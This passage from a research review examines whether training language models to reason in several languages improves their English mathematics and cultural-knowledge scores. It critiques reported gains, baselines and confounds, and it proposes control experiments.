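| School mathematics (MGSM) | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| MATH-500 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| PolyMath, medium difficulty | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Common-sense questions | 75.5 | 82.0 |
| Average | 66.8 | 70.6 |

With Llama 3 8B, all four scores also rose, and the average went from 46.9 to 48.6. These results are the best evidence so far that several languages improve a model's English reasoning. Both methods used the same training problems, so new facts can't explain the difference. However, reasoning in languages such as Thai and Bengali often takes more tokens, so the multilingual training may have used more compute.

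The gain is also less reliable than the table suggests. On English MGSM, it was 6.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but zero for one with 3 billion. When Wu and colleagues used four answers per problem instead of five, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.8, almost the same as with English answers. They also give two different MGSM scores for that model before training, 81.2 and 89.2. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison in the table, but using the higher score would reduce the average improvement over the untrained model from the reported 6.7 points to 4.7.

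Both methods produced models that reason mostly in English. With polyGRPO, more than 99% of the answers to Thai training questions were in English by the third pass through the data. The other languages seem to help the model find better ways to reason, which then work in English too. If that reasoning depended on a Korean or Thai way of organizing concepts, the model should have kept using that language.

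### Choosing a language for each question

Ye and colleagues trained the *x1* models to choose between English and one other language for each question. They had five models answer training questions in both languages, kept the better solution to each question, and trained the models on those solutions. This table shows the change for the three Qwen3 models.

| Size | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Food customs | Other cultural knowledge |
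|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 76.6 → 77.7 | 21.8 → 22.8 | 73.7 → 78.1 | 70.9 → 72.7 |
| 14 billion | 82.6 → 83.6 | 29.2 → 33.1 | 73.9 → 76.8 | 78.2 → 81.6 |
| 32 billion | 84.0 → 84.4 | 33.9 → 34.5 | 81.9 → 82.6 | 81.3 → 82.0 |

The trained models are compared with the untrained ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the choice of language from the effect of training on selected solutions. A proper control would have each model produce two English solutions and train on the better one. The cultural training had another advantage, because GPT-5-mini picked the better answers by comparing them with a description of the relevant custom.

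Still, some evidence suggests that the language a model thinks in itself matters for cultural questions. The *x1* version of Qwen3-4B recalled fewer cultural facts while reasoning, 2.7 per question instead of 3.4, but 53.4% of them were correct instead of 47.7%. This fits the earlier finding that models often can't use a fact in one language after learning it in another. A model that has read about a Chinese festival mainly in Chinese may recall it better when it reasons in Chinese. Ye and colleagues argue that larger models will keep this advantage, but the largest one gained only 0.7 points overall on each cultural test.

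### Different concepts, different texts or more randomness?

If some languages had concepts better suited to certain problems, the same languages should help different models with the same kind of problem. Gao and colleagues looked for such patterns in a 2025 study. In all three models, French was among the most useful languages for science questions, and Korean and English were among the most useful for school mathematics. They also found that different languages did best at different levels of difficulty. But the easiest level seems to have only 21 questions, so Spanish's lead over English at that level, 57.1% to 47.6%, is a difference of two questions.

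The choice of languages had a fairly small effect on Acc@4. Qwen scored 70.0% on the science questions with the average set of four languages and 74.3% with the best set. Because the best set was picked from 2,380 possible sets, its score is partly luck, and the true difference is probably smaller. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from varied attempts rather than from the concepts of particular languages.

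Where the choice of languages did matter, the cause seems to be unstable training. Wu and colleagues trained their smallest model with Spanish, French, Swahili, Chinese and Thai, and it scored 68.4 on MGSM in English. With Russian in place of Thai, it scored 25.2, which is worse than before the training. Differences between Russian and Thai concepts could not plausibly have that large an effect on school arithmetic. Because results vary this much, each method needs several training runs before a gain of three or four points can be trusted.

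So the gains in mathematics most likely come from extra variety in the attempts, and differences in training text best explain the cultural results. A model may also use different concepts in different languages, but the evidence for this is limited to isolated cases such as "undefined". Such differences are least likely to matter in mathematics, where Bogdanov and Huang found that some features can be swapped between languages while a model works on a problem.

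Researchers could separate these explanations by translating the successful Korean or Thai solutions into English before training on them. If the model improved just as much, the gain would come from the ideas in those solutions rather than the languages. Researchers could then test whether other languages are needed to find those ideas by sampling English attempts at a higher temperature, with the same average accuracy and variety as the multilingual ones. The experiment should include a much stronger model, because most of those tested here have 72 billion parameters or fewer and are far behind the best current systems.
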